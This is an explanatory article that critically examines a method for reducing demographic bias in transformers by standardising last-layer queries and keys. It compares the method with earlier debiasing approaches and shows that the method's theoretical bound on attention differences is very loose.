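# Normalising queries and keys in the final attention layer to reduce bias, and whether it works in generative language models

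## What are queries and keys, and how can attention differ between social groups?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models and many image classifiers, uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. For each pair of parts, the network compares two vectors, a query and a key, and the result determines how much one part contributes to the other. Lu, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Debiasing Attention Mechanism in Transformer without Demographics*, proposed normalising the queries and keys in the last layer and taking their absolute values, so that attention depends less on attributes such as gender or race. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *KLAAD*, objected that this change may damage a model's language ability, and that its value for text-generating models is uncertain because the only language model it was tested on was BERT, which is mostly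 used for classification.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in an image. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that share a structure but have different learned parameters. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. A residual connection around each of these parts adds its input to its output. Information already in a token's vector can therefore reach later layers even if attention gives it no weight.

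*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, using vectors of 512 numbers. The model splits each attention step into eight heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and works with shorter vectors of 64 numbers. The layer then joins the eight results and mixes them with one more matrix. Separate heads can track different relations between tokens, which a single head would average together. BERT Large, the larger of the two BERT models that Lu and colleagues tested, has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters.

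### Queries, keys and values

Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones. The query represents what the token looks for in other tokens, the key what it offers to be matched on, and the value what it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and with d coordinates in each query and key, the head computes

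Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Dividing each dot product by √d gives the attention logit and keeps the numbers in a workable range. If the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where training barely makes progress. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that each token's shares, called attention weights, add up to 1. Lu and colleagues instead call the logit, before the softmax, the "attention weight".

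This example uses invented numbers, with "She repairs engines" as three tokens and d = 4. It follows the third token, "engines", whose query is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Logit | e to the logit | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| repairs | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| engines | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

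The head's output for "engines" is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight: (0.33, 0.76).

If we replace "She" with "He", and the key of "He" is (0, 1, 0, 0), the pronoun's logit is 0 instead of 1. The weight on the pronoun drops from 0.24 to 0.11, and the weight on "repairs" rises from 0.67 to 0.79, although neither the query of "engines" nor the key of "repairs" has changed. Because the weights must add up to 1, changing one logit changes every weight.

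### Models that fill in words and models that continue text

BERT is a masked language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by picking 15% of the tokens in a text at random, replacing most of them with a placeholder, and having the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. Attention in BERT therefore runs in both directions, so "She" and "engines" can each attend to the other.

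To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds a small layer that takes the final vector of the CLS token, a special token at the start of every input, and outputs a probability for each label. The developer then trains the network further on labelled examples. The other tokens affect the label only through the information that attention carries into the CLS token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 account of fast classifiers, calls this a suboptimal bottleneck because other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the CLS vector discards.

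An autoregressive model, such as GPT or Llama, generates text by predicting the next token from the earlier ones. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones by setting their attention logits to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. In the example, "repairs" could draw on "She" and on itself but not on "engines". The model makes a prediction at every position, so the last layer's vector for each token matters to some output. Devlin and colleagues matched their smaller BERT to the first GPT in size, and masking is nearly the only architectural difference between the two.

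### Fairness gaps

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or religion, that should not affect how a model treats people. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes group fairness as approximate equality between social groups on a chosen statistic. Three such statistics are common for classifiers with a yes-or-no output.

Suppose that a bank's model screens 100 loan applicants from each of two groups:

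| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Of these, accepted | 40 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, accepted | 10 (20%) | 9 (15%) |
| All accepted | 50% | 37% |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, which is 13 percentage points here. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between their true positive rates, the shares of creditworthy applicants whom the model accepts, and is 10 points. Lu and colleagues compute the equalised odds gap as the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, which gives (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 points. A gap of zero means equal treatment by that measure.

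The choice of gap affects whether a model counts as fair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail on parity, because it would accept 50% of group A and 40% of group B, but its other two gaps would be zero. Gallegos and colleagues point out that group statistics of any kind can also hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

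### Language ability and bias in language models

Cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred. Perplexity is e raised to that average. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, the cross-entropy is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform guess among four tokens. Lower is better for both. BERT's training loss is also a cross-entropy, but it covers only the selected tokens and uses context from both sides, so it is not comparable with an autoregressive model's cross-entropy.

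Four benchmarks for social bias recur in this literature. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) asks multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, with a context that either settles the answer or leaves "unknown" as the only correct one. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences that differ only in the group they name, with 50% as the ideal. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and compares a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation, which tests language ability as well as bias. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) has models continue 23,679 openings from Wikipedia articles and scores the text they generate for qualities such as sentiment and toxicity.

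Nangia and colleagues designed the CrowS-Pairs score for masked models, which can estimate the probability of each word that a pair of sentences shares from the words on both sides of it. They knew of no tractable way to do this reliably with left-to-right models. Later users have substituted ordinary sentence probabilities, which include the probability of the group term itself, so a sentence with a common name can get a higher score than one with a rare name for reasons unrelated to any stereotype.

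### Two meanings of "attention difference"

Researchers use "attention difference" for two quantities. Lu and colleagues mean a gap between group averages. With w for the attention logit between two tokens and a for the protected attribute, they define

δ = E[w | a = 0] − E[w | a = 1]

where E stands for the average over all examples from a group. If the logit between the CLS token and a certain image patch averages 1.4 over photographs of women and 0.9 over photographs of men, δ is 0.5. The photographs may differ in any number of other ways.

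The other quantity comes from two versions of a sentence that differ only in a group or stereotype term, like the "She" and "He" versions above. Kim and colleagues ran 1,357 pairs from CrowS-Pairs through Llama-3.2-3B, a generative model, and compared the two versions' final-layer attention position by position. The largest gap was in the row or column of a bias-sensitive token in 48.45% of cases, compared with 9.10% under random assignment. The average gap was 0.0022 at positions in those rows and columns and 0.0010 elsewhere.

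They conclude that the model gives disproportionate attention to demographic terms in stereotyped contexts, but the comparison with chance is weak evidence for that. When the bias-sensitive token is the word that differs between the sentences, its query and key change directly, so a harmless swap of "Tuesday" for "Thursday" might well produce the same pattern. The causal mask adds to the effect, because attention among the tokens before the swapped word is identical in both sentences. *Bias A-head?* (2023), a study of individual heads in BERT and GPT, has a better control. It compares heads it identified as biased with regular heads, and in the regular heads the switch from stereotype to counter-stereotype produced no significant change in attention.

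A model can show one kind of difference without the other. If changing "he" to "she" raises a logit by 1 in half of all sentences and lowers it by 1 in the other half, every pair shows a difference but the group averages are equal. If online comments about women tend to cover different subjects from comments about men, δ may be large even though changing the pronoun in any comment would not change the logit.

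Equal attention does not guarantee equal outputs either. Suppose that "He" had the same key as "She" in the worked example, but a value of (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The attention weights would match, but the head's output would still move from (0.33, 0.76) to (0.09, 1.00). Lu and colleagues blame discrimination on biased values as well as misallocated attention, and they add a separate training step for the values. The feed-forward network can also carry bias into the output, whatever attention weights the last layer assigns, because it acts on each token's whole vector. That vector includes the part that arrives through the residual connection, where earlier layers may have stored information about gender or race.

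A difference in attention between social groups also does not by itself show that a model's answers will be biased. Parrish and colleagues caution that bias in a model's internal representations does not necessarily lead to biased outputs, and a difference in attention is one step further from the answer a user receives.

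## How does the method change queries and keys, and what did it build on?

Lu and colleagues build on TADeT and DSA, two methods that change an image classifier's attention to make it fairer. Both require the protected attribute of every person in the training data. AttenD, which does the same for text models such as BERT, needs only lists of words for social groups. Lu and colleagues' method uses no group information in training, so it cannot compare the groups and correct the difference directly.

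### Earlier methods

TADeT (Targeted Alignment for Debiasing Transformers) grew out of a measurement of bias in a vision transformer. In *Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment*, Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) trained the model on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. One task was to predict whether a person was smiling. They chose high cheekbones as the protected attribute because it had the largest equalised odds gap. The model recognised 92.8% of smiles on faces with high cheekbones but only 67.8% on other faces.

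They then averaged the last layer's queries and keys over each group. Among smiling people, the two groups' average queries were 5.82 apart and their average keys 3.07 apart. Among people who were not smiling, the distances were 2.4 and 0.49. Sudhakar and colleagues concluded that much of the bias is in the queries. The comparison is rough because the distance between two averages depends on how long the vectors are. Their network also used the same weights for keys and values, unlike most transformers.

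TADeT adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the distance between the groups' average queries, computed separately for smiling and unsmiling faces so that it does not make the queries for smiling faces more like those for unsmiling ones. The second uses an adversary, a small network trained to predict the protected attribute from the CLS token's query, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail.

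Training with these penalties cut the distance between the groups' average queries for smiling people from 5.82 to 0.01, but the equalised odds gap fell only from 15.9 to 14.8 points. The groups' difference in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) fell much more, from 9.2 to 2.4 points. Together, these figures imply that the gap in false positive rates grew from 6.7 points to at least 12.3.

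Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a different approach, called DSA, in *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*. They first train a network to predict a person's gender while making it as bad as possible at the real task, such as recognising grey hair. They then find the few patches of a photograph (three in the main tests) that matter most to this network, and alter them so that it gets the gender wrong. These patches might show red lips or eye shadow. Finally, they train the real classifier on both the original and the altered photographs, penalising any difference in attention weights between the two versions. This trains the classifier to distribute its attention the same way whether or not the cues to gender are visible.

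On hair colour in CelebA, DSA lowered the equalised odds gap from 27.6 points under ordinary training to 25.6, and the demographic parity gap from 31.9 to 23.4, with slightly higher accuracy. When Qiang and colleagues dropped the attention penalty and kept the altered photographs, the equalised odds gap rose to 29.3 points, so the improvement on that measure depended on the penalty. They also ran TADeT on this task, and it reduced the demographic parity gap to 24.2 points but raised the equalised odds gap slightly, to 28.5.

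DSA needs gender labels for the training photographs, but not once the classifier is in use. It also assumes that cues to gender and cues to the target label lie in different patches, which Lu and colleagues consider too strong an assumption. Qiang and colleagues chose hair colour as the target label partly because hair overlaps little with the other facial features that reveal gender. Smiling would be a harder target label, since the mouth shows both the smile and any lipstick.

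AttenD works on text. Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*, took sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and appended the words "he" and "she" as a second input. In some of BERT's heads, "doctor" gave far more attention to "he" and "nurse" more to "she". AttenD trains the model further so that each word of the sentence gives equal attention to all the group words. Its loss has two parts:

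- For each word, the squared difference between its attention to the first group word and its attention to each of the others.
- The squared difference between the model's attention among the sentence's own words and that of a teacher, an unaltered copy of the original BERT.

The first part counts twice as much as the second. The model could satisfy the first part by spreading its attention evenly over any second input, which would ruin its performance on tasks that compare two sentences. To prevent this, Gaci and colleagues replaced the group words with random words in 80% of the training steps, and in those steps had the model copy all of the teacher's attention. The F1 score on a test of recognising paraphrases fell from 92.3 to 80.4 without this precaution, and to 91.2 with it.

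AttenD needs only short lists such as "muslim, christian, jewish", not labels on individual examples. Lu and colleagues describe their method as the first to make transformers fairer without demographic information. They do not mention AttenD, which had already come close to doing this.

The main results for BERT are below, next to those for counterfactual data augmentation. This older method balances the training text by swapping words that refer to different groups, and does not change attention directly.

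| | Attention score (higher is more equal) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | StereoSet language-modelling score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 82.25 | 60.48 | 83.70 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 78.61 | 55.06 | 81.38 |
| AttenD | 93.78 | 54.58 | 82.27 |

The attention score is the correlation between the attention that a sentence's words give to one group word and the attention they give to another, averaged over sentences and multiplied by 100. AttenD was bound to score well because it trains the model for equal attention. The score can also miss unequal attention, since the correlation would still be perfect if every word gave "he" exactly twice as much attention as "she".

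CrowS-Pairs is the better test, and there AttenD removed more than half of BERT's excess preference for stereotyped sentences, while its language modelling score fell by 1.4 points. Gaci and colleagues take this as evidence that bias in attention affects the model's predictions. The data augmentation result weakens that argument, because that method reached almost the same CrowS-Pairs score even though its attention score got worse. Equalising attention seems to reduce stereotyped preferences in BERT, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for reducing them.

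### Standardising the queries and keys

Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels because collecting people's gender or race is expensive and can violate their privacy or the law. They built on TADeT's finding that queries differ between groups, but doubted that correcting the queries alone would be enough, so they change both queries and keys in every head of the last layer.

The layer first computes queries, keys and values in the usual way. It then replaces each coordinate of each query by

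|(coordinate − mean) / standard deviation|

where the mean and standard deviation describe that coordinate over everyone in the data, whatever their group. Keys go through the same operation with their own means and deviations. The rest of the attention calculation stays the same.

Suppose one coordinate of the query averages 3 for women and 1 for men, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the data contain equal numbers of women and men. The overall mean is 2. The variance within the groups is 1 and the variance between their means is also 1, so the overall variance is 2 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. After standardisation, the women's mean is (3 − 2) / 1.41, or about +0.71, and the men's is about −0.71.

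The groups are still as easy to tell apart as before. Their means are now 1.41 apart instead of 2, but the spread within each group has shrunk by the same factor, from 1 to 0.71. Standardisation shifts and rescales everyone's coordinate in the same way, so it cannot remove a difference between groups, but it does limit the size of that difference. With two groups of equal size, the standardised means can never be more than 2 apart, however far apart the original means were. Lu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that uses this limit.

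After standardisation, women in the example cluster around +0.71 and men around −0.71. Taking the absolute value folds one cluster onto the other. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the average absolute value is 0.82 for each, and the coordinate no longer carries any information about gender. This works without gender labels because the overall mean happens to lie halfway between the two groups.

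Taking absolute values removes less of the difference between groups when one group is much larger, because the overall mean is then close to the larger group's mean. If 90% of the people in the example were women, the standardised means would be +0.17 and −1.54, and the average absolute values would be 0.70 and 1.57, so about half of the standardised difference would remain.

A fold also treats useful and unwanted differences alike. If the coordinate had averaged 3 for people with blond hair and 1 for everyone else, in equal numbers, folding it would have erased information that a hair-colour classifier needs. TADeT avoids this by comparing only people with the same target label. Lu and colleagues' method has no such safeguard in the queries and keys, although the values and the residual connection still carry the information forward.

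During training, the means and deviations change as the network learns. Lu and colleagues handle this as batch normalisation does, a common technique for stabilising the training of neural networks. For each batch of training examples they compute the batch's own mean and standard deviation, and they keep running versions of both, which start at 0 and 1. After each batch they update the running mean by

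new running mean = 0.9 × old running mean + 0.1 × batch mean

and they update the running deviation in the same way. The 0.1 is called the momentum. If every batch had a mean of 2, the running mean would be 0.2 after one batch, 1.30 after ten and 1.99 after fifty.

When the trained classifier runs, the layer standardises new examples with the stored running values. It therefore needs no batch, and the result for one person does not depend on who else is being classified, only on that person's example and whether the new examples resemble the training data. Suppose photographs from a different source raised both averages in the example by 1, to 4 for women and 2 for men. The layer would still subtract the old mean of 2, and the average absolute values would be 1.43 for women and 0.56 for men instead of 0.82 for both. The difference between the groups would return even though both had shifted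 by the same amount.

### What the absolute values discard

In ordinary attention, the signs of the coordinates matter. A query and a key that point in the same direction have a large positive dot product, and if they point in opposite directions it is large and negative. A head can therefore seek out some tokens and avoid others. Absolute values remove this option. Take the query (1, −1) with two tokens whose keys are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and assume that all of these numbers are already standardised:

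| | Token with key (1, −1) | Token with key (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with signs | +2 | −2 |
| Attention weight with signs | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Dot product after absolute values | +2 | +2 |
| Attention weight after absolute values | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first token matched the query perfectly and the second was its opposite. Afterwards the head cannot tell them apart.

Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *PolaFormer*, provide a formula that makes the loss precise. They write q⁺ for the vector that keeps the positive coordinates of q and has zeros elsewhere, and q⁻ for the vector that holds the sizes of the negative ones, so that q = q⁺ − q⁻. With the same notation for k, the dot product is

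q·k = (q⁺·k⁺ + q⁻·k⁻) − (q⁺·k⁻ + q⁻·k⁺)

The first bracket contains the coordinates where the query and key have the same sign, and the second contains those where their signs differ. Taking absolute values changes the minus between the brackets to a plus, so differing signs raise a token's attention score as much as matching signs do.

Meng and colleagues studied linear attention, a group of faster methods that replace the softmax. Many of these methods set negative coordinates to zero, which leaves only q⁺·k⁺. In their analysis, this discards important information and makes attention too even, so that a query about a bird's wing also picks up poles in the background. Their design handles the two brackets separately and improved results on vision tasks by up to 4.6%, though it also includes a learned function that sharpens attention. Their work is only indirect evidence about Lu and colleagues'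 method, because that method keeps the softmax, preserves the size of negative coordinates and changes a single layer.

Taking absolute values should also make attention more even in the changed layer. If the standardised coordinates are independent and normally distributed, a typical query's logits have a standard deviation across keys of about 1 before absolute values are taken and about 0.60 after. Smaller differences between logits produce more equal attention weights. The average logit also rises, but this doesn't affect the weights because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An ordinary head could widen those differences again by learning longer queries and keys, but here standardisation cancels any change in length.

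Average attention maps on CelebA are consistent with this calculation. Lu and colleagues found that an ordinary network focused on facial features when classifying hair colour, while theirs spread attention more evenly across the photograph. They consider this an improvement because the face is irrelevant to the task. Some of the evenness may follow from the arithmetic alone. If so, the layer would also attend less sharply on tasks where sharp attention is useful.

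A network trained with absolute values from the start can partly adapt. It can represent two opposed features with a separate coordinate for each, using the size of the value to indicate that the feature is present, instead of distinguishing them by the sign of a single coordinate. This uses more of the limited number of coordinates in each head. A layer that has already learned to rely on signs could not adapt this way if the absolute values were added later without further training.

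### Aligning the values

In a second step, Lu and colleagues try to make the values more alike across groups. The layer uses the new logits between the CLS token's query and all tokens' keys to select the tokens with the highest logits, two in the main tests, and joins their value vectors into one vector. A small additional network maps this to a new vector z. Training then moves the z vectors of examples closer together if they have the same target label and further apart if they have different labels.

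The loss for this step comes from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, who developed it to train image classifiers. For a given example i in a batch, it is the average, over all other examples p with the same target label, of

−log( exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ / τ) )

where the sum runs over every other example k in the batch. The temperature τ determines how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity, and Lu and colleagues set it to 0.07.

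Suppose a batch contains a blond woman, a blond man and a dark-haired woman. The blond woman's z vector has a similarity of 0.5 with the blond man's and 0.7 with the dark-haired woman's, so the network has grouped the two women together. The fraction in the formula is 0.054 and the loss for the blond woman is 2.91. If the two similarities were swapped, the fraction would be 0.946 and the loss 0.06. Training therefore pushes the network to represent blond people similarly, without using gender labels.

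Most batches are less helpful than this one, however. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that blond men make up about 1% of CelebA and blond women about 14%, so about 93% of the blond people in the collection are women. A network can remove most of the loss by representing blond women similarly, and lipstick or long hair would work as well as hair colour for this.

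Lu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing earlier evidence that supervised contrastive training on whole images leaves a classifier unfair. They attribute this to the correlation between target and protected attribute, so they align only a few values instead of the representation of the whole image. The tokens with the most attention should contain what the task is about, such as the hair, and little else. This argument depends on the first step already drawing attention away from gender. In their tests, alignment alone had almost no effect on fairness.

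It also depends on attention being a good guide to what matters in an image, which Qiang and colleagues give some reason to doubt. They tried a simpler version of DSA that masked the patches with the highest attention in their gender-predicting network. This version gave an equalised odds gap of 28.8 points, compared with 27.6 for ordinary training and 25.6 for the full method. They attribute this to attention weights reflecting only queries and keys, not what the values contribute.

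The alignment loss applies only during training, alongside the usual cross-entropy loss for the target label. In use, the classifier differs from an ordinary transformer only in the standardisation and absolute values in its last layer. Training does not use protected attributes, but researchers still need group labels for a test set to measure whether the fairness gaps have changed.

### Why only the last layer changes

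Lu and colleagues accept that bias is spread through all the layers of a network, but they change only the last one, partly to save resources. With BERT Large, training a single added layer took 7,253 MiB of graphics memory, compared with 16,493 MiB for training the whole network.

Their other reason is a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues, who studied classifiers that rely on misleading cues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, with 95% of the training birds on the background that matches their type. An ordinary network trained on these images learned to use the background. In the worst-performing combination of bird type and background, it classified only 73.8% of birds correctly. When they replaced all backgrounds with plain grey at test time, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey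 backgrounds. The first network had therefore learned features that distinguish the two types of bird but gave them too little weight.

If the useful features are already there, a new final step may be enough to make use of them. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the last part of each trained network, a linear classifier that turns the final features into a label, and trained a new one on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. Accuracy in the worst group changed as follows:

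| Dataset | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Image classifier | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Image classifier | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | BERT | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | BERT | 65.9% | 74.7% |

The improvements were smaller for BERT than for the image classifiers. Average accuracy also fell on every dataset, for example from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

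These experiments give Lu and colleagues' method less support than the citation suggests. The layer that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained was a linear classifier, which has no queries or keys. More importantly, they retrained it on balanced data, which requires group labels for at least a small set of examples. From balanced data, the classifier can learn that the background or the person's gender does not predict the label. Lu and colleagues train on the original, unbalanced data, where the misleading cue still works for most examples. Ordinary training therefore seems to provide features from which a last layer can make fairer predictions, but these experiments did not test whether standardisation and absolute values lead the layer to use them.

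Evidence from BERT also favours changing more than one layer. Gaci and colleagues found larger differences in attention to group words in the lower layers than in the upper ones. They had planned to correct only the most biased heads and tried between 10 and 100, but correcting every head in the network worked best. They think the differences are larger in lower layers because those layers respond more directly to individual words, while upper layers receive a mixture of information from the whole sentence. By the time the last layer computes its queries and keys, earlier layers may have spread information about gender over many tokens.

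Lu and colleagues apply the method differently to images and text. In the main image tests, they train a small eight-layer vision transformer from scratch and change the attention in the eighth layer. For text, they add a new layer on top of a pre-trained BERT, which is the 25th layer in BERT Large. Only this new layer has standardised queries and keys, and the classifier uses its output CLS vector. To keep the comparison fair, they also add a layer with normal attention to the ordinary BERT models. They train all the layers together in the main text tests, and only the new layer in a separate test.

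The added layer was never trained to fill in missing words, so it had no earlier training to undo. The label depends only on the CLS vector, so the queries of all other tokens in that layer make no difference. In each head, the method therefore alters a single set of attention weights, which determines what the CLS token takes from the rest of the sentence. The residual connection adds the result to the CLS vector that BERT's own layers have produced with ordinary attention.

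## What does the bound on attention differences prove?

Lu and colleagues justify standardising the queries and keys and taking their absolute values with a theorem that bounds δ, the difference between two groups' average attention logits. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but the bound is very loose. For two groups of equal size and an attention head of the usual size, it still allows the average logits to differ by about 72. A shorter argument gives much tighter bounds without requiring absolute values.

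### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns one query and one key, such as the query of the CLS token and the key of a certain image patch, over all the examples in the data. It rests on three assumptions:

- There are two groups, with base rates λ0 and λ1 that add up to 1.
- Within each group, every coordinate of the query and the key follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The two groups may have different means and variances.
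- Within each group, each coordinate of the query is independent of the same coordinate of the key.

Independence makes the average of a product equal to the product of the averages. In ordinary attention, δ therefore depends only on the groups' mean queries and keys:

δ = (1/√d) Σⱼ (mean of qⱼ × mean of kⱼ in group 0 − mean of qⱼ × mean of kⱼ in group 1)

If training doubles all the means, δ becomes four times as large, and nothing in the formula stops this growth. Lu and colleagues therefore call δ "unbounded" in an ordinary transformer. After standardisation and absolute values, they prove that

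|δ| ≤ √d [ (√(2/(πλ0)) + √(λ1/λ0))² + (√(2/(πλ1)) + √(λ0/λ1))² ]

The bound depends only on the base rates and d, the number of coordinates. It is the same whatever the groups' means and variances, and whatever parameters the network has learned.

### The proof

The proof starts with one coordinate of the query. Let Δ be the distance between the two groups' means, and σ0 and σ1 the standard deviations within the groups.

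1. The overall variance is σ² = λ0σ0² + λ1σ1² + λ0λ1Δ². The first two terms come from the spread within the groups and the last from the distance between them.
2. Standardisation moves the group means to λ1Δ/σ and −λ0Δ/σ. Since σ² is at least λ0λ1Δ², the mean of group 0 is at most √(λ1/λ0), however large Δ is. Since σ² is also at least λ0σ0², the standard deviation of group 0 is at most 1/√λ0.
3. If a normal distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, its average absolute value is at most s√(2/π) + |m|. With the limits from step 2, this gives √(2/(πλ0)) + √(λ1/λ0) for group 0. Swapping λ0 and λ1 gives the limit for group 1.
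4. The same limits hold for the key. By independence, a group's average product of query and key coordinates is at most the square of its limit.
5. The difference between the two groups' average products is at most their sum.
6. Adding up d coordinates and dividing by √d leaves a factor of √d.

Two of these steps make the limit looser than necessary. Step 3 combines the largest possible mean with the largest possible standard deviation, but a group cannot have both, because the mean is largest when all the variance lies between the groups and the standard deviation is largest when it all lies within one of them.

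Step 5 loosens the bound more. Taking absolute values makes both average products positive, and the difference between two positive numbers is never more than the larger one. Step 5 uses their sum instead, which doubles the limit when the groups are equal. Because of this step, the proof only limits how large each group's average can be and never compares the groups with each other. It would work just as well if taking absolute values did not make the groups more alike.

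### How much the limit allows

Heads in the original transformer and in BERT have d = 64, so √d is 8. For two equal groups, each of the two squares in the formula is 4.53, so the limit is 8 × 9.06, or about 72. In MultiNLI, one of the text datasets Lu and colleagues used, the groups make up 92.9% and 7.1% of the examples, which raises the limit to about 359.

A difference of 72 is very large because the softmax raises e to the power of each logit. In the image tests, Lu and colleagues divide each photograph into 16 patches, which makes 17 tokens with the CLS token. If all 17 logits are equal, each token receives 6% of the attention. Raising one of them by 10 gives that token 99.9%. A patch could therefore receive 6% of the attention in photographs of men and almost all of it in photographs of women, with a difference in logits less than a seventh of the 72 that the theorem allows.

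Logits in trained networks also vary much less than this. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the distance between the highest and lowest logit in every head of two of Google's Gemma language models, which were given a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. The distance averaged 5.69 in the smaller model, with a range of 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 in the larger model, with a maximum of 32.74. A limit of 72 is more than twice the largest of these distances, so it would hardly constrain heads like these.

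### Tighter limits, with and without absolute values

This derivation is not in Lu and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their assumptions and the means from step 2. Suppose the layer standardises the queries and keys and keeps their signs. One coordinate of the query then has group means λ1Δq/σq and −λ0Δq/σq, and the same coordinate of the key has λ1Δk/σk and −λ0Δk/σk. Let r = ΔqΔk/(σqσk).

- By independence, the average product is λ1²r in group 0 and λ0²r in group 1.
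- The difference is (λ1² − λ0²)r, which equals (λ1 − λ0)r because λ0 + λ1 = 1.
- Since σq is at least √(λ0λ1) times the size of Δq, and likewise for the key, the size of r is at most 1/(λ0λ1).
- The difference per coordinate is therefore at most |λ1 − λ0| / (λ0λ1), which is the same as |1/λ0 − 1/λ1|.

For equal groups this is zero. In the earlier example, standardisation puts women at +0.71 and men at −0.71. Suppose the keys behave in the same way. The average product is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 for women and (−0.71) × (−0.71) = 0.5 for men. The two minus signs cancel, so the average logits are equal even though the queries and keys still encode each person's gender.

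With absolute values, the second moments (the averages of the squared coordinates) limit the difference between the groups. After standardisation, the average square over all the data is 1. This equals λ0 times the average square in group 0 plus λ1 times the average square in group 1, so the average square in group 0 is at most 1/λ0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |q| × |k| in group 0 is at most the square root of the product of the average squares of q and k in that group, which is at most 1/λ0. The limit for group 1 is 1/λ1. Both averages are positive, so they differ by at most the larger of 1/λ0 and 1/λ1.

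Multiplying by √d gives the limits for a head with 64 coordinates:

| | Equal groups | 92.9% and 7.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Published theorem | 72 | 359 |
| Standardisation and absolute values, from second moments | 16 | 113 |
| Standardisation alone | 0 | 104 |

The limit with absolute values holds without assuming normal distributions or independence. The limit for standardisation alone requires independence, or at least that the query and key coordinates are uncorrelated within each group. If they are correlated, the two groups' average products can have opposite signs, and the limit rises to the larger of 1/λ0 and 1/λ1, which is the same as the limit with absolute values. Taking absolute values therefore does not improve the guarantee, whether or not the coordinates are correlated.

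All of these limits hold only if the layer standardises each query and key with its own mean and standard deviation. Lu and colleagues mention only the mean and standard deviation "in a batch", which could also mean statistics pooled over all the tokens. In that case, a token's average may not be zero after standardisation, and the difference may not vanish even for equal groups.

### A limit is not a reduction

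Lu and colleagues present the theorem as evidence that their operations reduce the difference in attention between groups. But the theorem only limits the difference after the operations, and the difference before them may have been smaller. The examples below meet all the theorem's assumptions. Each has 64 coordinates with the same means and standard deviations, for both queries and keys.

| Women | Men | Share of women | Original δ | Standardised | Standardised, with absolute values |
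|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, s.d. 1 | Mean 1, s.d. 1 | 50% | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean 3, s.d. 1 | Mean 1, s.d. 1 | 90% | 64 | 18.8 | 15.8 |
| Mean 0, s.d. 3 | Mean 0, s.d. 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

(The table gives the size of δ, without its sign.)

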